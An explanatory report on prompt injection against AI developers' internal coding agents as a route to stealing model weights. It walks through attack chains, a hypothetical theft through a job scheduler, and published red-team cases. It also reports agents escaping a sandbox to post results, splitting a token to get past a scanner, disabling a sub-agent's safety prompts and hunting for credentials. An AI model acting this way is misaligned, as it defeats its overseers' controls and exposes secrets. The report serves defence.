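# Prompt injection against AI developers' internal coding agents as a path to model weights

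## Model weights, coding agents and prompt injection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the company that built it. The companies that train the largest models also use them internally. Their staff assign programming and research tasks to AI agents, which read files, write code and run commands on the company's systems. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that the agent's model will read, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. If the attack works, an outsider without a login may be able to direct the agent toward the model weights, the company's most valuable files.

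### Weights, and why a copy is worth stealing

A large language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The model's architecture is the plan of the calculation and is fairly compact. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies and adds, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good. Developers save the weights at intervals during and after training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

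A model's weights contain nearly everything its developer paid for. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights, and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. By RAND's reckoning, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. These figures are for older models, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

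Lost investment is only part of the harm from stolen weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the strictest of RAND's five security levels for weights, pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that a developer adds before release. The developer then can't control who uses the model or for what, and it can't revoke the copy as it could a stolen password. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak involved AI agents.

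Research ideas and model architectures are also worth stealing. Thiergart considers research ideas much harder to protect than weights, since a valuable one may fit in a few lines of code, and RAND notes that an engineer can memorize an architecture. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

Several copies of a model's weights exist at any time. A training cluster holds the current weights in its chips' memory and writes checkpoints to a storage system during training. Inference servers, the machines that answer customers' requests, hold the released model. The developer can't just disconnect these servers from the internet, because customers expect answers at any hour. Researchers also load checkpoints to test them or train them further. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on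 researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to do this less.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers rare evidence of how far copies of a model's weights can spread. During an internal security test, a group of the company's agents broke out of their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. No outsider was directing them. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI then locked down the family of models mainly responsible. By July 23, staff had reported all of that family's workloads shut down, but six days later they shut down one more checkpoint, a little-used one that the first sweep had missed. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from "their original research locations" and began changing the keys. In a post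 accompanying the report, OpenAI said that it was "further controlling access to model weights".

According to RAND, fewer people and programs need to read the weight files than one might think, because most work with a model requires only sending it inputs and getting outputs back. An interface can provide this without letting anyone copy the files. The danger from a misdirected agent depends heavily on how closely a company's actual permissions match this limited need for access.

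### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, ordinary software that turns the model's output into commands, file reads and network requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes the harness as the layer that manages prompts, access to tools and the order of steps. The two together make an agent, and they work in a loop:

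1. The harness assembles a text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser.
2. The model reads the text and writes a continuation, which may include a request to use a tool, in a format the harness recognises.
3. The harness checks the request against its permission rules, asks the user for approval if the rules call for it, and carries out the action.
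4. The harness adds the result to the text (the contents of a file, a web page, an error message) and sends the whole thing back to the model.

The loop ends when the model writes an answer that contains no further request. An engineer who asks the agent to fix a failing test may set off dozens of rounds in which it opens files, searches documentation, edits code and reruns the test. The engineer may look at only a few of these rounds.

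In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) divide AI coding tools into three generations: tools that completed a line of code (2020 to 2022), chat assistants (2022 to 2024) and, since 2024, agents with access to files, the command line and the web. Agents can run their own output, whereas a person generally had to copy or accept the output of the earlier tools before it could do any damage.

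Other computers on the network check an agent's credential, a password, key or token that proves its holder may act, but they can't judge the agent's intentions. An agent that runs in an engineer's terminal usually works with whatever credentials the engineer's session holds. An agent that runs automatically, such as when somebody proposes a code change, uses the credential of a service account, an identity that belongs to a program. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is an example. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) explains that Codex tasks run in managed containers, copy the user's code from the hosting service GitHub, and identify themselves there with short-lived tokens. The vulnerability could have exposed those tokens. It was a conventional programming error and didn't involve manipulating a model, but it shows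 that an agent's working environment contains something worth stealing even when the agent behaves as intended.

### Instructions and data in one stream

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the AI system and tries to override its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, a document or a code comment. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions for the recipient's email agent to gather and forward sensitive messages. The indirect form is more relevant to an outsider targeting an AI developer's internal agents, because the outsider cannot type into those agents but can write things they may read.

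The weakness has been publicly known for about four years. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples of input text that made OpenAI's GPT-3 stop following its instructions. Within days the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Preamble, a security firm, says it had privately reported the same weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and showed it working against applications that fetch outside content. Maloyan and Namiot still cite that work for the idea.

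Willison's analogy helps explain why prompt injection has persisted. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never reads the entry as a command.

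Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The standing instructions, the user's request and any web page the agent has fetched all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Maloyan and Namiot write that the model processes instructions and data "through the same neural pathway". The harness can mark where each part came from, but the markers are also tokens, and the model is only trained to heed them. No mechanism enforces them. Developers also train models to rank their sources, with the system's instructions first and fetched content last. Maloyan and Namiot read the evidence as showing that this reduces successful attacks but does not eliminate them.

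Coding agents are also hard to protect because their work requires them to follow some of the instructions they read. Software comes with installation notes, bug reports list the steps that reproduce the bug, and error messages often suggest a command to fix the problem. An agent that refused all such instructions would be safe but nearly useless. The model therefore has to judge whether its user would want a particular instruction followed, and an attacker can word a planted instruction to look like one the user would approve.

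### The confused deputy

A coding agent that misuses its access because of a prompt injection is an example of what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program with legitimate access that is tricked into misusing it by someone without that access. Norm Hardy, a programmer, used the term in 1988 to describe a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, gave that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

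A hijacked agent, meaning one that carries out an attacker's instructions with its user's access, fits the description closely. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack called Toxic Agent Flow, in which the attacker hides instructions in a public bug report on GitHub. A developer's agent reads the report through a connection that holds the developer's access token. The token covers both private and public repositories, and the connection doesn't require confirmation for each file, so the agent can fetch private material and put it where the attacker can see it, for instance in a proposed code change. No password check fails, because GitHub receives a valid token and a permitted request.

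This makes the attack hard to stop with defences that check only who is making a request. It also means the attacker may never need to steal a credential. Sometimes the agent leaks a token that the attacker then uses directly, but in other cases the agent uses the token for the attacker, who never sees it.

### Five links from planted text to copied weights

For an outsider to obtain weights in this way, five things have to happen in order:

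1. Planted content reaches an internal agent.
2. The model follows it.
3. The harness acts on the model's output and exposes a credential, or uses one on the attacker's behalf.
4. The credential leads to weight storage, either directly or by way of other systems.
5. The weights leave the company's network.

In a hypothetical attack, an engineer at an AI company asks her coding agent why a training job keeps crashing inside an open-source library. The agent searches the library's public discussion pages and opens a thread about the same crash, where an attacker posted a reply the week before. Most of the reply is sound advice, but it includes an instruction, worded as a diagnostic step, to collect the machine's settings and attach them to the thread. The model follows this instruction as part of the fix, and the harness runs the commands because its rules allow them. The settings include a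 token for the system that schedules jobs on the training cluster. The attacker uses the token to submit a small job, which runs under an account that happens to have permission to read the team's checkpoints. Over several days, the job copies one checkpoint in pieces to rented storage elsewhere. If the scheduler had refused connections from outside the company, the attacker would have had to keep working through the agent, which is slower and gives the engineer more chances to notice.

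Some practitioners use the phrase "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum uses it to think about risk. An agent with all three properties can leak anything it can read. Stealing weights usually requires more, because the fourth link is a path from the agent's ordinary environment to a weight store it may have had no reason to access.

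As of autumn 2026, there is no publicly known case of an attacker using prompt injection against an AI developer's internal coding agent to steal model weights. This is limited reassurance, because a company might not notice such a theft or might not disclose it. Some steps in this path are much better supported by evidence than others.

The first two links are the best documented, though on targets other than AI developers' internal agents. In one set of tests, which Maloyan and Namiot summarise but did not rerun, researchers planted 314 payloads in the project files that coding editors read as configuration. Between 41% and 84% succeeded, depending on the attacker's aim. Toxic Agent Flow provides evidence for the third link, also outside an AI developer.

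The closest thing to a real case at an AI developer also concerns the third link, but it involved no planted text. In July 2026, researchers from the security startup Hacktron broke into the server behind OpenAI's public discussion forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that they found sign-in tokens there that also worked on ChatGPT, some of them belonging to OpenAI employees. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* adds that the takeover extended to Codex and, through it, to a connected GitHub account. The researchers then typed requests into ChatGPT as an employee would. They could read files in a private repository, and they had the chatbot propose a harmless change to a documentation file as proof. They stopped there and reported the flaws, for which OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI said its review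 found only "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes. People familiar with the repository told the Journal that it holds the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. Hacktron started partway along the path, with a stolen session instead of an injected instruction, and found that controlling an employee's AI account also gave it the employee's access to code.

The best public evidence for the fourth link is again the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which no attacker was steering the agents. On July 19 they gained full control of a machine in the company's research environment and moved on to connected systems, where they obtained tokens for the services that manage OpenAI's secrets and cloud identities. The incident shows that agents can move laterally inside an AI developer's network, using one system to get into the next. It is an inference that a hijacked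 agent could do the same for an outsider and reach a store of checkpoints.

The fifth link has been demonstrated on a small scale. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace on a simulated corporate network. The testers started with stolen credentials, so they needed no injection, and they steered Anthropic's coding agent through a feature meant for storing its notes. The agent found a 1 GB file, split it into three parts and uploaded them to Anthropic's file service. All the traffic went to the address the agent normally contacts, which made it hard to tell from ordinary work. Darktrace has not seen the technique used in a real attack. A one-terabyte checkpoint would be a thousand times larger than the test file, and a transfer of that size is considerably harder to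 disguise as a coding agent's ordinary work.

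## What internal agents can reach

A hijacked agent acts with its user's access, so the risk to weights depends partly on which tasks an AI developer gives to agents and which accounts the agents use. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a fair amount about the tasks but much less about the accounts.

### How much work agents do

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code is auto-generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

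In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company looked through Slack messages and other internal records and graded the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude "leads" work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

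OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents, working alone, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also reported that, at list prices, the median researcher's agent usage came to $2,400 a day in October, and usage at the 90th percentile came to $23,000 a day. Someone running agents on that scale can read only a small part of what the agents do.

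The companies reported all of these numbers themselves, and the numbers measure how much work agents do, not what they can access. A company could have agents write all of its code without giving them access to any checkpoint. But heavy use probably leads companies to give agents broader permissions. An agent that lacks a permission stops and waits for someone to grant it, and these delays hold up more work as a company relies more on agents.

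### Where an agent's access comes from

In the simplest arrangement, an agent runs on an employee's machine under the employee's account. Unless a sandbox prevents it, an agent on an engineer's machine can typically use a GitHub token, keys for logging in to other computers and a signed-in session with a cloud provider. Some of these credentials are stored in files, and others in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the session that started it. The agent can also read any model checkpoint that the engineer's account can read.

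The engineer is also the person best placed to notice something wrong, though this protection is weaker than it sounds. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and gradually stop paying close attention to them. The tool's built-in rules allow file reads and text searches without approval because they change nothing, so an agent can read a credential file without asking the engineer.

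Agents also run in continuous integration (CI) pipelines, the automated systems that build and test code when someone changes it or opens an issue. An agent there normally uses a service account. Anthropic uses an agent of roughly this kind, an automated Claude reviewer that reads each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. A reviewer needs little more than the ability to read code and leave comments. But pipelines also publish software and deploy it to live systems, so they often hold credentials for those jobs as well as a token for the repository. A careless configuration can expose all of these to an agent that needs only the repository token. Anthropic's description of its reviewer doesn't cover the reviewer's permissions.

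Usually nobody watches a pipeline as it runs. People tend to open its log when something has failed, so a hijacked agent that finishes its assigned task gives them no reason to look. Approval requests don't help either, because nobody is there to answer them.

An agent on a research cluster, the shared machines where a company trains and tests models, is likely to be closest to the weights. To be useful, it needs permission to start and stop jobs, read datasets and logs, and write results to storage. Training jobs reload saved weights from storage after a crash, so some accounts on the cluster must be able to read them.

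Anthropic describes one case of an agent working with this kind of access. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it found the debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. Claude must have been able to inspect live training jobs and run its own tests. Anthropic doesn't say whether the same access would have let it open those jobs' checkpoints.

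At this scale, most monitoring is automated. According to Mint, every action on Anthropic's main internal platform passes through a monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. These figures don't measure how much the checks miss. They also cover only one platform, and Anthropic's agents may run elsewhere under different scrutiny.

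### Mishaps with no attacker involved

Accidents provide some of the best public evidence of what internal agents can reach, because an agent can't damage or expose something it can't access. Anthropic's post on auto mode, a feature that has a model decide in place of the user whether to allow an action, gives three examples from an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches (separate lines of work in a shared code repository). Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. The log also records attempts to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database, one that live services depend on.

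Anthropic attributes all three incidents to models that were trying to help and went further than the user intended. The permissions matter more here than the motive. Deleting the branches required write access to a shared repository. Uploading the token required being able to read an engineer's credential and send files to the cluster. The attempted migrations suggest that an agent working on code could at least try to contact a live database, although Anthropic doesn't say how far the attempts got.

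The token is the most worrying of these for weight security. The upload put a copy of one person's credential on a cluster that other people and programs may use. An attacker who already had access to that cluster might have found the token there without hijacking any agent.

The post also gives examples, which Anthropic adapted from the log, of what auto mode should block. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking permission, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. The agent did this because it was stuck, but an attacker would want a hijacked agent to run the same search. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the cluster's jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic notes that the job could have belonged to somebody else. In a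 third, to share a script for debugging, an agent wrote a command to post it to GitHub's text-sharing service, outside the company.

It is unclear how often this happens. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set was hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate the rate, but it shows that the three published mishaps weren't the only ones.

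### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI had more serious trouble with a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company had already announced that this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. On July 20, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given staff limited access to the model, then paused that access after seeing behaviour its tests had not caught.

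One of the incidents occurred during an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit results as a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

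Nobody had planted anything, and the contest's instructions were honest. The model still put text it had read while working above a direct order from the people it worked for, and it broke through a security barrier to follow that text. An indirect prompt injection relies on the same mistake. The incident doesn't prove that an attacker could have caused it, since the model may have followed the contest's rules because they were relevant to its task, but an attacker can also write instructions that look relevant.

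In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and had its code reassemble them at runtime. It explained, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

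OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a few of the earlier situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the previous safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity.

One of those misses is among the most specific public evidence of an agent's reach inside an AI developer. The model found that a resource it had been using was gone, and it began logging in to other live pods, which are groups of programs that a cluster runs together as a unit. It got into pods belonging to the employee it was working for, but failed to get into other employees' pods. OpenAI doesn't report any restriction on using the employee's credentials to move between that person's own pods. If that pattern is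 typical, a hijacked agent can immediately reach roughly everything its user has running, so the choice of user is very important to an attacker. However, this is only one replay, and OpenAI doesn't say what the pods contained.

The monitor also missed a case in which the model started a second coding agent with its safety prompts turned off, although the task didn't require that. Limits offer little protection against a hijacked agent if it can turn them off for the agents it starts.

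OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the July post and said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. By August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company had reduced standing privileges (access an account always has, whether or not it needs it) and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Some accounts presumably had more access than they needed before then, but it is not clear whether agents were using them.

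### Which jobs need the weights

RAND's point that most work with a model needs only an interface holds better for some research jobs than for others. The table distinguishes what the running program has to load from what an agent needs to do the work. It describes how these jobs generally run, and individual companies may arrange them differently.

| Job | What the program loads | What the agent needs |
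|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) | A full checkpoint, which it adjusts and saves again | Permission to start the job and see its results |
| Interpretability (studying how a model computes its answers) | A full checkpoint, with its internal values open to inspection | Often the loaded model itself |
| Evaluation | Usually only test questions, which it sends to a server that runs the model | An interface for inputs and outputs |
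| Serving (answering users' requests) | The full released model | The serving code, and often just a small stand-in model for tests |
| Monitoring a training run | Logs and measurements | Permission to read them |
| Preparing data, building tools | No weights | No access to weights |

Interpretability is the hardest of these to separate from the weights, because researchers read and alter the values that pass through a model while it computes, and they often write new code to do so. A company can offer an interface that returns some of these values, but a researcher with an unusual question may need something the interface doesn't provide. Evaluation is much easier to separate, because although somebody has to load a new checkpoint onto a server, the agent that writes the test questions and scores the answers doesn't need access to the checkpoint.

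The division in the table may not hold for fine-tuning, because a job may be able to read checkpoints that the agent starting it cannot, as in the hypothetical attack through the job scheduler. If the agent also writes the job's code, it can have the job copy those checkpoints. Permission to run arbitrary code under the job's account therefore gives an agent nearly the same access as permission to read the weights. A company that counted only the agents with direct access to weight storage would miss this route.

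OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents work on several of these jobs. OpenAI put their success rate when working alone at 79% for monitoring training runs, which needs only logs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing inference and serving code. The lower rates offer little reassurance, because an agent that launches a training run badly may still have had permission to launch it. The percentages also don't measure what the agents could read.

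No AI developer appears to have published how many agent identities can read a checkpoint, or how many employees' accounts can. An agent on an employee's machine inherits that employee's access. Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents doesn't indicate how many of them can reach weights, because thousands might share one account that is barred from weight storage, or a handful might run under accounts that can open every checkpoint the company has.

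Companies are becoming somewhat more open about what agents do. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six at the time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Those evaluators could count the accounts that can reach weight storage, but the public might not learn the number. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. A list of the accounts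 that can read its weights would be useful to thieves as well as competitors, so the company would have an even stronger reason to withhold it.

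## How planted text reaches an internal agent

An AI developer's internal agents read a lot of text written by outsiders, including bug reports, open-source libraries, research papers and datasets. These sources differ in who can write to them, which agents read them, and whether the harness presents their text to the model as untrusted. AI developers have published little about how their internal harnesses handle outside text, so most of the evidence comes from commercial coding agents, including the public versions of Claude Code and Codex.

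Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, mapped the entry points of eight widely used coding agents and found several in each. They read the source code where they could, reverse-engineered some of the other agents, and intercepted the messages that agents sent to their models. They withheld the agents' names because they were still disclosing the flaws to the vendors.

| Entry point | Agents open to it, of eight | What the user sees or does |
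|---|---|---|
| Rule files in the project folder | 8 | One agent gives a notice, seven give none |
| Stored memory | 1 | The user has to act, and gets a notice |
| Contents of files | 8 | Three agents include any file the user views; five ask before reading |
| Names of files and folders | 8 | Three agents always include them; five do so only after a further step |
| Web searches, web pages or a browser | 7 | A notice |
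| Built-in tools that read issues and pull requests | 2 | A notice |
| Descriptions of connected tools | 8 | Nothing, once the user has installed the tool |

Users got a notice when text came from the web, a source they may already distrust. They mostly got none for rule files and tool descriptions, although the harness places both among the model's instructions. A notice also warns only the user, so the model still has to distinguish planted instructions from legitimate ones. Vendors have probably changed these products since 2025, so the table shows where text gets in more reliably than it shows how any current agent behaves.

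### Issues and pull requests

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or a pull request (a proposed change) on a public repository, and AI developers keep public repositories for their coding tools and software libraries. Triage agents label new issues and look for duplicates, review agents comment on pull requests, and coding agents attempt fixes. When Anthropic's Claude Code action for GitHub reviews a pull request, it can read the changed lines, title, description and comments, according to Microsoft (2026). GMO Flatt Security shows a workflow in which Claude Code checks whether an issue is a duplicate, and warns that an attacker could manipulate the agent if the workflow handles untrusted text.

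Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that researchers used pull request titles and issue comments to hijack agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Willison (2026) describes an issue title that could steer the triage agent of the coding tool Cline.

An agent may see text that a person reading the same page does not. GitHub accepts HTML comments, which are notes in a page's markup, and never displays them, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them in full. A maintainer can therefore read an issue carefully and still miss instructions planted in it.

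The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a harness that failed to mark such text. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and running projects. Agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. Microsoft had protected the connection with spotlighting, a defence that wraps outside text in markers so that the model can tell it from instructions. The defence covered wiki pages and build logs, but not pull request descriptions, where an attacker would most naturally write.

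The security firm Manifold Security demonstrated an attack that this made possible. A contributor to one project opened an ordinary-looking pull request with instructions in a hidden comment. When a reviewer asked an agent to look at it, the agent started a pipeline in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the contributor couldn't open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request. The attack worked with GitHub's Copilot and Claude Code. The vulnerability was still unfixed on July 21, 2026.

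For the attack to work, the reviewer must have more access than the attacker, which Manifold considers normal, and the agent must be able to use its tools without asking for approval. The attacker also needs permission to open a pull request. On a company's private projects, the attacker would usually be a contractor, a partner or someone using a junior employee's stolen account.

### Hidden text on GitHub, counted

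In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) measured how often people leave hidden text for agents on GitHub. They collected all public issues and pull requests created there between June 1 and September 30, 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 48 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from a partial public archive, mostly from the previous nine months. They also examined the README files (the introductory pages) of the two million most-starred repositories.

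Software first searched the 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display, and found some in 4.9 million. Two language models then picked out 13,141 items whose hidden text seemed to be for AI agents. In sixty percent of these, the hidden text came only from the repository's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. People checked the remaining 5,251 by hand, which left 2,281 findings, or about 16 per million items searched.

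| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | A request for the AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A request that agents leave one part of a form to the human |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | A false update to a labelling agent's instructions |

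Hostile text made up about 2% of the findings and appeared in one in 3.3 million items. Two thirds of the findings were projects' messages to their own agents, nearly all written by project insiders. The models had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual check found that only 32 of them were, so an automated count alone could greatly overstate the problem.

The attacks were rare but targeted. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent run by the project, usually its triage agent, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers must have read the project's configuration. Nineteen were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search company Elastic. In April 2026, two issues on OpenAI's Codex repository targeted the triage agent's secrets. In August, an issue on the repository for Anthropic's GitHub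 action included a forged maintainer's note meant to change how the agent classified the issue. The study measured what people posted, so it doesn't show whether the companies' own agents obeyed.

The low rate is only weak reassurance for an AI developer. An attacker targeting one company's agent needs only one issue that works, and the study didn't count visible instructions, such as a believable list of debugging steps. But some of the attacks look like security researchers' work. None of the goals that Nakibly and Babo describe involves model weights, and the most common goal was stealing credentials. A triage agent on a public repository is also probably among the agents furthest from weight storage.

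### Third-party code and its documentation

An agent much closer to the weights may still read outsiders' text in the libraries that its code depends on. A library's maintainers can add text to it, and so can anyone whose contribution they accept and any attacker who takes over one of their accounts. A coding agent that installs, debugs or updates the library may read its files, and sometimes reading them is the purpose of the task. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both promote their agents for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source libraries.

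Planted text can reach the model without the agent opening a file. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker can put an instruction in a file's name, and that three of the eight agents always sent their model a list of the names in the project. With those agents, the name of a malicious folder in an outside component would reach the model as soon as the user had downloaded the component. Agents read outside files with the same tools they use for the company's own code, and a harness that doesn't record where each file came from can't mark the outside ones as untrusted.

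Attacks in documentation seem to be rarer than attacks in issues. Nakibly and Babo found them in the READMEs of only four of the two million repositories, and two of the four were renamed copies of the others. They found none in a further 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories. This fits the incentives, because a README attack usually requires maintainers to attack their own users. But one of the four was in the kind of repository that a research agent at an AI developer might well read, that of the open AI model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Its README contained hidden instructions for any coding agent to download the files, start a container and run the full training sequence without asking the user to confirm.

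*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how ordinary setup notes can lead an agent to give an attacker access to a developer's account. Hall and Engelbrecht, who work for Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), built a normal-looking project and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent followed the setup notes, installed the package and hit an error whose message recommended an initialisation command. The agent ran the command, which started a script that looked up a record in the internet's domain name system and executed the text it found there. The attacker controlled that record, and so gained an interactive session under the developer's account.

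Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch it. The second claim is too strong, since a scanner could flag a script that executes whatever it downloads. But the attacker can change the record at any time without touching the repository, so even a careful review can't establish what the script will run the next day. A person who followed the same notes would also have fallen for it, but a developer using an agent is less likely to look at the script before it runs.

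### Instruction files, and OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA

Many projects contain files written specifically for agents, commonly named AGENTS.md, and some coding tools have their own versions, called rules files. These files describe the project's conventions, and the harness passes them to the model as trusted context. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change them, and so can any program that runs in the project folder.

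NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a 2025 test of what a malicious dependency could do with such a file. The company's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, wrote a small library and a sample program that used it. They asked Codex, with its internet access turned off, to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the program, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of all summaries.

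Codex added the delay. It also followed an instruction to leave a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the change, and the summary of its pull request didn't mention the delay.

The red team reported this to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't add significantly to the risk of a compromised dependency and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this assessment fair, because the attacker's code must already be running before it can rewrite the file.

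OpenAI's argument holds when that code already has the access the attacker wants. A malicious package inside a training job could read the job's checkpoint directly, so instructing an agent would add little. In NVIDIA's test, the library was confined to an isolated environment without internet access, where it could have edited the program itself. Going through the agent gave the attacker a modest but real advantage in concealment, because it also produced a pull request with an innocent description. OpenAI had asked whether reviewers would see the delay among the changed lines, and NVIDIA answered that manual review has limits.

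In other cases, including the Azure DevOps attack, the attacker starts with only text and has no code running. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on a security research blog, describes a tester who planted instructions in a GitHub issue and had Codex investigate it with internet access turned on. Codex followed the instructions and gave the tester remote control of its environment. The tester got past the list of permitted addresses by renting a machine in Microsoft's cloud. Backslash Security, a company that sells security products, warns that the command-line version of Codex trusts an AGENTS.md file in a repository the user didn't write, so whoever controls the repository can instruct the agent without a malicious dependency.

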